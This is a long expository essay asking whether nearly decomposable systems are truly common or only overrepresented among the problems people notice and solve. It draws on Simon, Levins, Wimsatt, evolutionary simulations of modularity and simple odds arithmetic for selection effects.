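# Are decomposable problems common, or only the ones people notice and solve?

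## Simon's question and what a selection effect would be

A complex system is decomposable if people can divide it into parts and learn most of what they want to know about each one without studying the others. Much of science and engineering relies on this. Physiologists study the heart apart from the liver, and a car maker gives the engine and the brakes to different teams. The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) thought that most of the complex systems people know come close to this ideal. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives examples from physics, chemistry, biology and social life. But Simon also suggested that people may know so many systems with weakly linked parts because they fail to notice or understand other kinds.

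The paper is still read. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, a commentary for an anthology of complexity science's founding papers, recommends it on four counts: complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Simon gave the doubt two short paragraphs and left it open, but it has practical consequences. Biologists look for a part responsible for each function because that has worked before, and planners split a research problem among many workers, human or artificial, because earlier problems split well. Both groups are generalising from known cases, which may be unrepresentative.

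### Rooms, cubicles and weak walls

Simon defined a hierarchic system as one made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses to treat as elementary. Nobody in the system has to give orders, so the term covers a body with its organs, tissues and cells, or a book with its chapters and paragraphs, as well as a firm with bosses and departments. Simon even counted a diamond as a very flat hierarchy and nylon, a chain of identical units, as a limiting case. This definition is so broad that it includes almost anything large, so it means little to say that most complex systems are hierarchic. Near-decomposability is a narrower property that might turn out to be rare. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them.

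Simon explained it with the example of a building. The outside walls insulate perfectly, so no heat enters or leaves. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly. Each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that insulate badly. At the start, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later, the whole building has nearly one temperature.

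The mathematics is a table of coefficients. Write *r*ᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. The coefficient is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition inside a room, and small if a room wall separates them. For cubicles of equal size, and in suitable units, the temperature of cubicle *i* then changes at the rate Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ(*T*ⱼ − *T*ᵢ). Take an invented building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each, all four in a row:

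| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large numbers into square blocks along the diagonal. The entries outside the blocks are zero or small. Simon wrote ε (epsilon) for their upper limit, which is 0.01 here. A matrix of this form is called nearly decomposable.

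In any system that such a matrix describes, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others' internal states in the short run, and depends on the others only in an aggregate way in the long run. Suppose the four cubicles start at 10, 20, 24 and 30 degrees. Room A soon settles near 15 and room B near 27, each as if the other did not exist. Then the two rooms drift together towards 21, and the gap between them closes about 200 times more slowly than the gaps inside them did. During that drift only the room averages matter. If room A had started at 5 and 25 degrees instead, its average would still have been 15 and the later history would have been almost the same.

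Simon and Ando had published the mathematics a year earlier, in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems* (1961). They treated the case in which the entries outside the blocks approach zero, and represented the system as independent subsystems, one for each block, combined with an aggregate system with one variable per block.

Simon set no figure for how small epsilon must be, and the answer depends on how good an approximation the investigator wants. He granted that under a strict standard, very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. The choice of epsilon can also determine what the parts are. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. An epsilon just below the strength of a covalent bond divides a chemical system into its molecules. Bond strengths come in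 fairly distinct bands, so a chemist who moves epsilon a little will usually find the same molecules. Where there are no clear gaps between strengths, the parts depend on which epsilon the investigator chooses.

Simon's treatment of the economy has some of this looseness. Simon wrote that the flows of materials between industries showed a nearly decomposable structure, except that household consumption has strong links to most of the other sectors. He then modified the notion of decomposability slightly to make room for consumption. That may be reasonable economics, but it also shows how a system with one large exception can be counted as a confirming case.

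### The passage of 1962

Simon raises the doubt after observing that people asked to draw a face will nearly always draw the outline first, then eyes, nose and mouth, then pupils and lashes. People seem to store what they know in the same way, like a topical outline. A topical outline can record relations among the main parts and within each part, but not a detailed relation between a piece of one part and a piece of another, so people are likely to lose that information.

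Simon then stated that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, and that this greatly helps us to understand, describe and even "see" them. He also suggested reversing the proposition. If the world contains important complex systems without hierarchic structure, they "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". He reasoned that analysing such a system would require knowing and calculating the interactions of its elementary parts in such detail that the work would exceed our capacity for memory or computation.

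Simon asked whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it appears hierarchic because the aspects that are not hierarchic elude us. He left the question open. He argued that hierarchies evolve faster than other complex forms, so he thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, though perhaps not the whole truth.

Simon's sentence begins with "if" and continues with "may", so it does not assert that hidden systems exist. It says such systems may escape both our observation and our understanding, but the reason he gave supports only the second claim. Limits of memory and computation explain why someone would fail to *understand* a densely connected system, but not why anyone would fail to *observe* it. People noticed the weather long before they could calculate it. If calculation is the obstacle, then as computing improves, densely connected systems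 should make up a growing share of what science has explained. One could check this prediction, at least roughly.

Two other passages in the paper show which way Simon leaned. The first gives his "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description needs only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. Simon's illustration is Mother Hubbard, who could say the cupboard was bare without listing everything missing from it. To put numbers on the hypothesis, 1,000 things form 499,500 possible pairs. If each thing interacts appreciably with ten others, only 5,000 pairs matter, about one in a hundred, and a description can omit the rest.

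Simon offered the empty world hypothesis as a generalisation of near-decomposability, so a system can fit the hypothesis without being nearly decomposable. One example is a ring of 1,000 cubicles with identical partitions between neighbours. The matrix of their interactions is almost entirely zeros. But the cubicles don't form rooms, because the partitions between groups are the same as those within them, however the cubicles are grouped.

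The other place is a footnote to the sentence about memory and computation, which allows for systems that are not nearly decomposable. The physicist Walter Elsasser had argued in *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958) that the fine structure of a cell's protein molecules would gradually influence the cell's behaviour at every level. One can average such details away in an inorganic crystal but, Elsasser thought, not in a living cell. Simon called this a fallacy because it ignored the simplification that hierarchic structure allows. He argued that one can separate the features of microstructure that govern slow development from those that govern fast metabolism, so biologists need not despair of untangling the causes. But Elsasser disputed that a cell separates in this way, so Simon was appealing to near-decomposability to answer a claim that a particular system lacks it.

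Simon's view seems to have changed little afterwards. *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, by Egidi and Marengo, reports that in letters, and in a conversation a year before his death, Simon still treated interdependence and decomposability as something like a unifying principle for all viable organised systems. Little (2013), in *Simon on complexity*, compared the 1962 paper with the chapters on complexity in the 1996 edition of Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon had added material on chaos, in which small initial differences grow into large ones, but had not changed his position on near-decomposability. Little and Paul Cilliers both think Simon should have changed it. In his introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper, Cilliers accepts that complex systems have hierarchic structure but calls it "a little optimistic" to assume that the links cutting across that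 structure matter less. Those links are nonlinear, meaning that their effects are not proportional to their causes, so a weak link may have a large effect. The building example does not capture this, because its heat flow is linear. Neither critic measures how often weak links have large effects in real systems. Little's example, the uprisings of 2011, is a plausible guess about how a broken phone chain might change the course of a protest.

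### Dividing a system and dividing a task

Decomposition here means dividing a system, a function or a task into parts that people can study or work on separately. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, which opens their book on how life scientists explain mechanisms, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) write that a scientist who uses decomposition assumes that a small number of subordinate functions together produce the behaviour of the whole, and that these functions interact very little. Localization is the further step of assigning one function to one particular physical part, as when someone says that the back of the brain is responsible for vision.

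A system can be divided into separate functions even if those functions can't be localized. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, points out that a company's purchasing department can be spread all over the company and that the subroutines of a computer program typically have no distinct physical location. Purchasing is still a separate function, and we can describe what it does without describing sales. So failing to find a function's components in one place does not prove that it has no separable components.

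The structure of a system also differs from the structure of a task, as an example in Simon's paper shows. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly must expect to test about half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries each, or 500 in all. Both safes have the same ten dials, and the task becomes divisible only because the burglar can now tell when each dial is correct.

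A task can also be easy to divide when the system it concerns is not. For example, ten people can each count the neurons in a tenth of a brain, however densely those neurons interact. A long list of tasks that people completed in parts is therefore weak evidence that the underlying systems are decomposable.

Egidi and Marengo make a related distinction between a system's actual architecture and the "conjectural" decompositions people make when a problem is too big for their limited powers of calculation. People treat the pieces as independent, so they almost inevitably ignore some real dependencies and make systematic mistakes.

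### Filters and imposed structure

A selection effect is a misleading pattern that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be noticed, solved or reported.

Selection can happen first when people notice a system. Simon remarked that we detect the organelles of a cell much as we detect raisins in a cake, as visibly distinct lumps, and people may never think a system without lumps is worth naming. Selection can happen again when people try to solve a problem, because memory and computation are limited. It can also happen when they report results. A team that splits a problem into five pieces and gets an answer will publish it, but a team that gives up after two years because each piece kept depending on the other four may have nothing to publish.

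Imposed structure is a different error, in which the parts appear in a description because of the method of analysis and not because the system has them. For example, Simon noted in passing that the formal hierarchy of an organisation exists only on paper, and that the real organisation has many relations that follow other lines. An analyst who works from the organisation chart will find a tidy tree of departments in every firm, even one where everybody deals with everybody. Bechtel and Richardson warn that research results may likewise be artefacts of the simplifying assumptions that made the research possible.

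With a filter, every case on the list may be genuine, but others are missing, and the remedy is to find them. With imposed structure, some of the listed cases are wrongly counted as decomposable, even if none are missing, so they have to be re-examined with a method that does not assume parts. Both errors make decomposable systems seem more common than they are, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

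Bechtel and Richardson are fairly hopeful about detection. They quote Simon's sentence about systems that escape us and reply that the risk, if it is real, should show up as failures of explanation. An investigator can assume decomposability, build a model on it and see how closely the model matches the system's behaviour. They add that a failed decomposition often teaches more than a successful one, because it exposes unsuspected influences. This method can check for imposed structure if the model faces a test it could fail, but it can check for the filters only if the failures are recorded.

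### A thousand problems

To illustrate how strong a selection effect can be, suppose that 300 of 1,000 research problems are decomposable, and that researchers solve 60% of those and 5% of the rest.

| | Problems | Share solved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decomposable** | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| **Not decomposable** | 700 | 5% | 35 |
| **All** | 1,000 | | 215 |

A historian who reads only about solved problems finds that 180 of 215, about 84%, were decomposable, even though every problem is described accurately. The true figure among all problems, solved and unsolved, is 30%.

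The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of decomposable cases divided by the number of others. Let there be *D* decomposable problems and *N* others, and let researchers solve them at rates *s* and *t*. The solved problems then number *Ds* and *Nt*, and dividing one by the other gives

odds in the record = (*D*/*N*) × (*s*/*t*).

The odds in the record equal the true odds times the ratio of the solving rates. In the example, the true odds are 3 to 7 and the ratio is 60/5 = 12, so the recorded odds are 36 to 7, or 180 to 35. Noticing and reporting change the odds in the same way, and the ratios multiply if each rate is measured among the problems that passed the previous filter. Three filters that each let decomposable problems through at only twice the rate of other problems multiply the odds by eight, which would turn a true share of 30% into a recorded share of 77%.

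Two claims are easily confused. The strong claim is that decomposable systems are not especially common, and that selection or imposed structure produces the whole appearance that they are. The weak claim is that they may well be common, but the record overstates how common. Suppose the solving rates stay the same, but 700 of the 1,000 problems are decomposable instead of 300. The record then shows 420 decomposable problems out of 435, or 97%. The weak claim holds because the true share is only 70%, but the strong claim fails because most of the problems are decomposable. Simon's "at least half the truth" rules out the strong claim and leaves room for the weak one.

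Nobody can tell from the record alone which situation they are in, because the record gives one number and the rule has two unknowns. Recorded odds of 36 to 7 are equally consistent with a world where 30% of problems are decomposable and the ratio is 12, one where 10% are decomposable and the ratio is about 46, and one where 84% are decomposable and the ratio is 1, meaning there is no filter. Collecting ten times as many solved problems would fix the recorded odds more precisely but would not rule out any of the three. Anyone who claims that decomposable problems are truly a minority, despite a record of 84%, has to show that the combined ratio exceeds about 5.

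Estimating that ratio requires evidence beyond the list of successes. A list of problems drawn up before anybody tried them would give it directly, since one could follow every problem and count the failures. Records of abandoned projects would be a poorer substitute. Experiments in which comparable groups attack the same problem, some dividing it and others not, could show how much of the failure comes from the dividing. One could also estimate the true odds independently, either from a theory of how complex systems arise or by measuring interactions in systems that nobody chose for being well understood. To test whether a method imposes structure, one can apply it to a system whose construction is already known and see whether it finds parts that are not there. McClamrock would judge whether the mind decomposes by the successes and failures of psychological theories, which by the odds rule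 is sound only if somebody counts the failures as carefully as the successes.

Decomposable problems are harder to count in practice than in the example, where 700 problems are non-decomposable by stipulation. Researchers usually learn that a problem was decomposable by decomposing it. An unsolved problem may have no separable parts, or it may have parts that nobody has found yet.

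## Theoretical arguments about how common decomposable systems should be

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, but he thought them "far from rare" in nature. He considered it unusual for nearly every variable in a natural system to affect nearly every other about equally. If he was right about both, either something in nature makes nearly decomposable systems common, or people see an unrepresentative sample. Theory can help with the first possibility, because a cause that produces weakly linked parts would do so whether or not anyone observed them.

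### Six switches and a lamp

A small example gives an idea of how few "vanishingly few" might be. Suppose six switches control a lamp, and a rule states whether the lamp is on for each of the 64 possible settings. Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function of six variables. Each setting allows two answers, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules, about 18 billion billion. With *n* switches, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that if *n* is above 260, a typical rule takes more bits to write down than there are atoms in the universe.

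Now suppose that three people divide the job of working out whether the lamp is on. One person sees three of the switches and reports a single yes or no, *g*. Another sees the other three and reports *h*. The third sees only the two reports and applies a rule *f* to them. This works only if the whole rule has the form *f*(*g*(three switches), *h*(the other three)). There are 2⁸ = 256 choices for *g*, 256 for *h* and 2⁴ = 16 for *f*, and there are ten ways to split six switches into two threes. That makes 10 × 256 × 256 × 16 = 10,485,760 combinations. Some combinations produce the same rule, so this is an upper limit on the number of rules that can be divided this way.

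| Switches | All rules | Divisible into halves, at most | Share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 65,536 | 12,288 | 19% |
| **6** | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 10,485,760 | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| **8** | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1 in 5 × 10⁶⁴ |

These figures are for exact decomposition, but Simon asked only that the links between parts be weak. Looser standards give much higher limits. If the divided team may be wrong in up to six of the 64 settings, the limit for six switches rises to 1 in 21,000. If the team must always be right but each observer may report two bits instead of one, it rises to about 1 in 6,600. For example, if the rule is that the lamp is on when at least four switches are on, each observer has to report how many of three switches are on. That count has four possible values, so it takes two bits. With three bits each, the observers can report everything they see, so every rule counts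 as divisible even though the third person applies the whole rule alone.

A bigger problem with the count is that it treats all 2⁶⁴ rules as equally likely. Drawing a rule this way amounts to tossing a coin for each setting of the switches, and no known process builds organisms or economies like that, so the count doesn't estimate how many real systems are decomposable. It does show that a record in which 84% of the cases were decomposable would need explaining. If nature did draw six-switch rules at random, such a record would require a filter that let decomposable cases through about nine trillion times as readily as the others. Such a strong filter is less implausible for large systems, since nobody could even write down a typical rule with 300 switches. But a world run by such rules would look like noise, and people can predict a good deal of the actual world.

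### Stable pieces

Simon argued that a complex form evolves from simple elements much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, because a disturbance then undoes only the latest piece of assembly. Forms that arise this way are hierarchic, so among the possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve".

Simon's argument explains how the parts of a hierarchic system came together, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay weakly linked. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria, so their history starts much as Simon would expect. Since then, most of the bacterial genes have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and a mitochondrion can no longer live on its own.

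Computer simulations of evolution give a further reason to doubt that decomposable systems should be common. A program makes random changes to a population of networks and lets the best performers leave the most copies. Researchers then check whether the resulting networks are modular, with many links within clusters and few between them. Modularity is close to near-decomposability, though it often refers to the number of links rather than their strength. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, report that simulations almost always produce networks that don't divide into subsystems. Non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because among the many possible links between modules there is nearly always one that raises fitness.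 Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, conclude that less modular designs could be better at most of what organisms do.

So if organisms are modular, something must be working against this drift.

### Goals that change piece by piece

The best-known candidate comes from a 2005 paper by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates to compute an answer from four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*. One goal was to return "yes" if exactly one of *x* and *y* was on *and* exactly one of *w* and *z* was on. The other goal replaced the middle "and" with "or". The two goals share both sub-problems and differ only in how to combine the answers.

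Circuits that evolved towards the first goal alone were compact but not modular, typically with ten gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits typically had eleven gates in three modules, one for each sub-problem and one to combine them. After a switch, evolution only had to rewire the combining module. Under these switching goals, which Kashtan and Alon called modularly varying goals, circuits also evolved a perfect solution in fewer generations than under a fixed goal, especially when the goal was hard.

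The 2009 paper by Kashtan and colleagues shows why this can happen, in a model small enough to solve by hand. A network turns two inputs into two outputs by means of a table **A** of four numbers, and its fitness is

*F* = *F*₀ − ε‖**A**‖² − ‖**Av** − **u**‖².

Here **v** is the input, **u** is the desired output, and ‖**A**‖² is the sum of the squares of the four numbers. The middle term is a small penalty for building the network, and the last term penalises wrong answers. A modular table has zeros off the diagonal, so each output depends on only one input.

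Suppose the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). Any table whose rows each add up to 1 achieves this. The modular table, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a building cost of 2ε. A table with ½ in all four places has a building cost of ε, because the squares of its entries add up to 1. Under this goal alone, evolution settles on the fully connected table. Now suppose this goal alternates with a second one, to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). If the first row is (*a*, *b*), the first goal requires *a* + *b* = 1 and the second requires *a* − *b* = 1, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The same reasoning gives (0, 1) for the second row, so only the modular table satisfies both goals.

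The explanation has limits even in the model, where both goals were modular to begin with, since one modular table can meet them both. Kashtan and colleagues say that most possible goals can't be divided like this, and that varying the goals at random usually disrupts evolution without producing modules. The theory explains decomposable organisms by assuming that their environments make decomposable demands, so Simon's question about organisms becomes a question about their environments.

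The effect may not be dependable. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a training programme for research on AI safety, tried to reproduce it and reported in *Introduction*, a post about its project on modularity, that the replication had "mostly failed". The team repeated only the 2005 paper's second experiment, in which small neural networks detect patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina", and used a simpler method of choosing which networks reproduce. They varied the mutation rate, the population size and the selection method, but got tangled networks every time, with alternating goals as well as with a fixed one.

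They suggested two possible reasons. If the same two goals alternate for thousands of generations, evolution may find a non-modular design that happens to be very good at switching between them. Or perhaps their search method could not find the modular solutions. The replication was inexact, so it doesn't show that the 2005 result was wrong. But the team fairly argues that an effect proposed as a general cause of modularity should survive small changes in the set-up.

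Other groups have had mixed results. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) got modular networks from alternating goals on almost the same retina task, though the effect was weak when the goals changed too slowly. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating targets did not increase modularity in a model of gene regulation under any combination of parameters. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting*, it is unclear how many natural environments change in a modular way.

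*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) offers some evidence from nature. It found that bacteria from more variable habitats had more modular metabolisms, the networks of chemical reactions that keep them alive. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* notes that the cause could run the other way, because bacteria with modular metabolisms may adapt more easily and so spread to more kinds of habitat.

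The correlation disappeared when Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis for 115 of the species with a newer version of the reaction database. The rank correlation between habitat variability and modularity was 0.31 with an early version and −0.03 with the latest. Between the two versions, the networks gained an average of 59% more chemical compounds and 69% more links, and their modularity scores, adjusted for size, fell slightly. The scores fell most for bacteria from variable habitats, where more of the new links joined compounds already in the database. Takemoto suspects that these additions blurred the modules.

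The early networks looked more modular, with too many separate parts, partly because biochemists had not yet recorded all the reactions. This happened even though no one had left out the missing links as a modelling assumption and no whole system had escaped notice. It bears on Simon's doubt as well as on the theory of varying goals.

### The price of a connection

Clune and colleagues proposed a simpler cause of modularity, which needs no change in the environment. Connections such as nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. If evolution favours networks with fewer and shorter connections, modules may appear as a by-product.

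To test this, Clune and colleagues evolved networks on the eight-pixel retina with a single fixed goal, detecting whether a target pattern appeared on both the left and the right. In 50 runs they selected for performance alone, and in another 50 they also selected for low connection costs. The cost counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks, because performance presumably matters more in nature. After 25,000 generations, they scored the modularity of the best network from each run with a measure called *Q*, which compares the share of links that fall inside clusters with the share expected by chance.

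| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Median modularity (*Q*)** | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **Left and right inputs in separate modules** | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| **Median share of correct answers** | 98% | 100% |
| **Generations to adapt when "and" became "or"** | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from a follow-up starting with networks that had already solved the first task perfectly. The low-cost networks adapted about twenty times faster, although they had never been selected for adaptability.

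Penalising connections favours modules here but favoured the tangled network in the two-by-two model because the researchers calculated the penalty differently. Kashtan and colleagues penalised the squared strength of each link, so two links of ½ had a lower total penalty than one link of 1. Clune and colleagues penalised the length of the links or, in a variant, their number. Penalising the number reverses the ranking in the two-by-two model, because the modular network has two links and the tangled one has four. Which penalty is more realistic probably depends on the kind of network. The evidence that evolution limits connections is strongest for blood vessels and nervous systems. For genes and metabolism, Clune and colleagues offer only plausible suggestions, such as the limited room near a gene for the proteins that regulate it.

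In a side experiment, they gave the networks a task with no separable halves, which was to detect whether any four pixels were on. Connection costs raised modularity even there, though less than on the divisible task. So a network can have visible clusters even when its function does not divide in a corresponding way. A biologist could easily make the mistake of assigning a sub-function to each cluster, because the clusters would be real.

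### Agreement about modules, not about their origin

When a stretch of DNA is duplicated and the copies then diverge, the resulting network can be modular without any selection for modules. Lorenz and colleagues discuss several models of this kind, but they cite evidence that the bacterium *E. coli* acquired most of its gene-regulating proteins from other organisms rather than by duplication. They add that duplication alone can't explain why modules persist when better non-modular designs are available. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner give another explanation in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010). Different tissues in one body need different patterns of gene activity, so a new pattern must evolve without disrupting the old ones, and separate modules make this easier. This could work in a stable environment, where goals don't vary.

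Günter Wagner, Mihaela Pavlicev and James Cheverud reviewed the field in 2007 and found growing agreement that organisms are modular but no agreement about why. The main open question was whether natural selection produces the modules or mutation is biased towards them. Five years later Lorenz and colleagues still saw no consensus.

Simon's question depends only partly on settling this disagreement. If varying goals, connection costs, duplication or specialised tissues produce modules on a large scale, some modularity exists independently of human habits of thought. But connection costs would make modules common wherever links take a lot of resources, while varying goals would produce them only where the environment changes in the right way. Without knowing which cause matters most, we can't say how far modules should extend beyond the well-studied networks. Researchers also built most of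 these models to explain modularity they already believed in. A successful model shows how modules can arise, but finding out how often they do requires measurement.

### Locality, and a weaker kind of decomposition

Physics offers a more general reason to expect simple structure, one that doesn't depend on evolution. Lin and colleagues asked why neural networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers can recognise a cat in a picture, when the number of possible rules for sorting pictures is unimaginably large. They argue that the laws of physics confine the data people care about to an "exponentially tiny fraction" of all imaginable data, and that the rules neural networks handle well are a similar fraction.

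One reason to expect decomposable systems to be common is locality, the tendency of things to affect mostly their immediate neighbours. For 100 small magnets in a row, each pointing up or down, an energy formula that allows every possible interaction, in groups of any size, needs 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, about 10³⁰. It needs only 5,051 if magnets interact only in pairs, 200 if only adjacent pairs interact, and three if the magnets and the links between them are also all alike. Lin and colleagues argue that the energy functions in physics tend to need similarly few coefficients.

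That gives Simon's "empty world" hypothesis some physical support. But the row of magnets, like the ring of identical cubicles, has no natural boundary between parts. Weather is local too, because air pushes only on the air next to it, yet a forecaster can't predict next week's weather in France from measurements made in France alone. So locality makes a system much easier to describe, but it doesn't divide the system into parts that someone could study separately.

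The evidence may also be affected by selection. Lin and colleagues' example data are natural images, sounds, drawings and text. People chose these data because they could already make sense of them, and people made the drawings and text. The physical argument doesn't depend on the choice of examples, but neural networks' success on such data is weak evidence about systems that people can't make sense of.

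Tomaso Poggio, who works on the theory of learning at MIT, has argued that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has a sparse compositional form, meaning that it can be built from simpler functions that each take only a few inputs. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. A computer works by elementary operations, each on a few bits. A diagram that shows every operation as a small function, with arrows from each result to the later steps that use it, is the compositional form. If the calculation is efficient, the diagram is of manageable size.

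Composing a calculation from simple steps can greatly reduce the number of neurons a network needs. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply *n* numbers together, which is over a million for 20 numbers. A deeper network can multiply the 20 numbers two at a time, using about four neurons for each of the 19 multiplications, or about 76, plus some to carry numbers forward.

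A function with this form often isn't "decomposable" in a sense that would help a researcher. Poggio's result limits how many inputs each step has, but not how the steps connect. Any step may use results from anywhere earlier in the calculation, so the diagram need not contain any blocks with few links between them. The result also guarantees that a decomposition exists, but not that anyone can find it. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns a message into a short string of bits by a long series of simple operations, which a laptop can run in well under a millisecond. Its designers arranged the operations so that changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the output. Someone who saw only messages and outputs would have little hope of working out the steps, or of learning anything useful by studying one part of the message at a time.

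The hash function is easy to follow for anyone who has its design. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring to an engineer who can inspect each step, but less so to a scientist who has to infer the steps from outside. It also covers nearly everything anyone could hope to compute. Because it covers both the hash function and Simon's building, a researcher can't use it to tell which of them a new problem resembles.

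### Systems whose parts evolved together

*Complex Systems*, a 1970 essay by the ecologist Richard Levins, gives the main theoretical reason to expect the opposite of what Simon did. It distinguishes three classes of system. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, as the temperature of a gas reflects the average energy of its molecules. In a composed system, the parts have properties of their own that people can study in isolation before working out how the parts interact. An engineer can test each component of a radio on a bench, for example. In an evolved system, the subsystems have evolved together and may not be separable, and it can be hard even to decide what the relevant subsystems are.

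Levins and Simon both reasoned from evolution but came to different expectations, because Simon considered how a complex form first comes together, while Levins considered what happens to parts that have long been adapting to one another. The simulations with a fixed goal routinely produce working circuits that no one can divide into meaningful pieces, which comes close to demonstrating Levins's third class. The ten-gate circuit is even smaller than the modular one. Selection for doing one job well seems to favour that kind of design, while selection for less wiring or for coping with new demands favours modules. Real organisms face both pressures, and there is no general theory of how they balance.

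But Levins described a possibility and didn't estimate how many systems belong to his third class. Systems in that class may also still be divisible for some purposes, because two subsystems that evolved together may interact weakly enough for an investigator to treat them separately, as physiologists do with the heart and the liver.

The strong claim, that selection or imposed structure produces the whole appearance of decomposability, is harder to defend because there are plausible causes of modularity that don't depend on an observer. Connection costs are probably the best supported of these, at least for nervous systems. These causes don't count against the weak claim, that the record exaggerates how common decomposability is. In the odds rule, a real cause of modularity raises *D*/*N*, the true odds, but doesn't change *s*/*t*, the ratio of the solving rates. A theory could put an upper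 limit on *s*/*t* if it showed how common decomposable problems are. For example, if it established that at least half of all problems are decomposable, recorded odds of 36 to 7 would mean that decomposable problems are solved at no more than about five times the rate of the rest. The theories give conditions under which modules appear, mostly in evolved networks, but no estimate of how often research problems meet those conditions.

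## How methods of analysis can make a system look decomposable

People have to examine real systems to find out how common decomposable ones are, but some of their methods can make a system appear to have parts it doesn't have. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, has written about this danger since the 1970s. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), Wimsatt works out when the old saying that a whole is more than the sum of its parts would be false.

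### The sum of the parts

Wimsatt calls a property of a whole aggregative if it doesn't depend on the arrangement of the parts. Such a property has to meet four conditions:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
2. Adding or removing parts changes it only in amount.
3. It stays the same when someone divides the whole into different pieces and puts them back together.
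4. The parts don't help or hinder one another in producing it.

The mass of a load of bricks meets all four. The total is the same no matter how a builder stacks the bricks or whether the builder weighs them singly or by the pallet, and no brick makes another one heavier.

Few properties are like this. The stability of a pile of rocks depends on which rock sits on which. Salt water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has four subunits that together take up and release oxygen more efficiently than four separate ones would. As far as Wimsatt knows, only the conserved quantities of physics, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, meet all four conditions however one divides the system.

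This standard is much stricter than near-decomposability. Levins's composed systems, such as radios, fail it because the arrangement of their parts matters, even though people can study those parts separately. So the rarity of aggregative properties isn't an argument against Simon. The standard is relevant here because many properties seem to meet it when they don't. This is usually because people have kept something fixed without noticing.

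Wimsatt illustrates this with four amplifiers that multiply the strength of a signal by 2, 3, 5 and 10. Connected in a row, they multiply it by 300 in any order, and an engineer can treat them as two bigger amplifiers with gains of 6 and 50. The gains multiply instead of adding, but they add on a logarithmic scale such as decibels, so Wimsatt counts the fourth condition as met. The total gain therefore looks fully aggregative.

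A set of amplifiers looks decomposable only while the amplifiers stay in a row. Suppose the signal splits into two branches, one with gains of 2 and 3 and the other with gains of 5 and 10, and the two outputs add together. The total gain is 6 + 50 = 56, but swapping the 3 and the 5 changes it to 10 + 30 = 40. Even in a row, the order can matter, because real amplifiers don't respond to very weak signals. If the amplifier with a gain of 2 ignores anything below 5 units, a signal of 1 unit that goes through the tenfold amplifier first comes out of the pair at 20 units. In the opposite order, nothing comes out. The example also depends on treating whole amplifiers as the parts, since sawing one in half would give pieces that don't amplify at all.

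Wimsatt thinks errors like these are "almost the rule rather than the exception" when people analyse complex systems, but the evidence for this is a set of well-chosen examples, not a count of how often such errors occur.

### Genes, chromosomes and convenient equations

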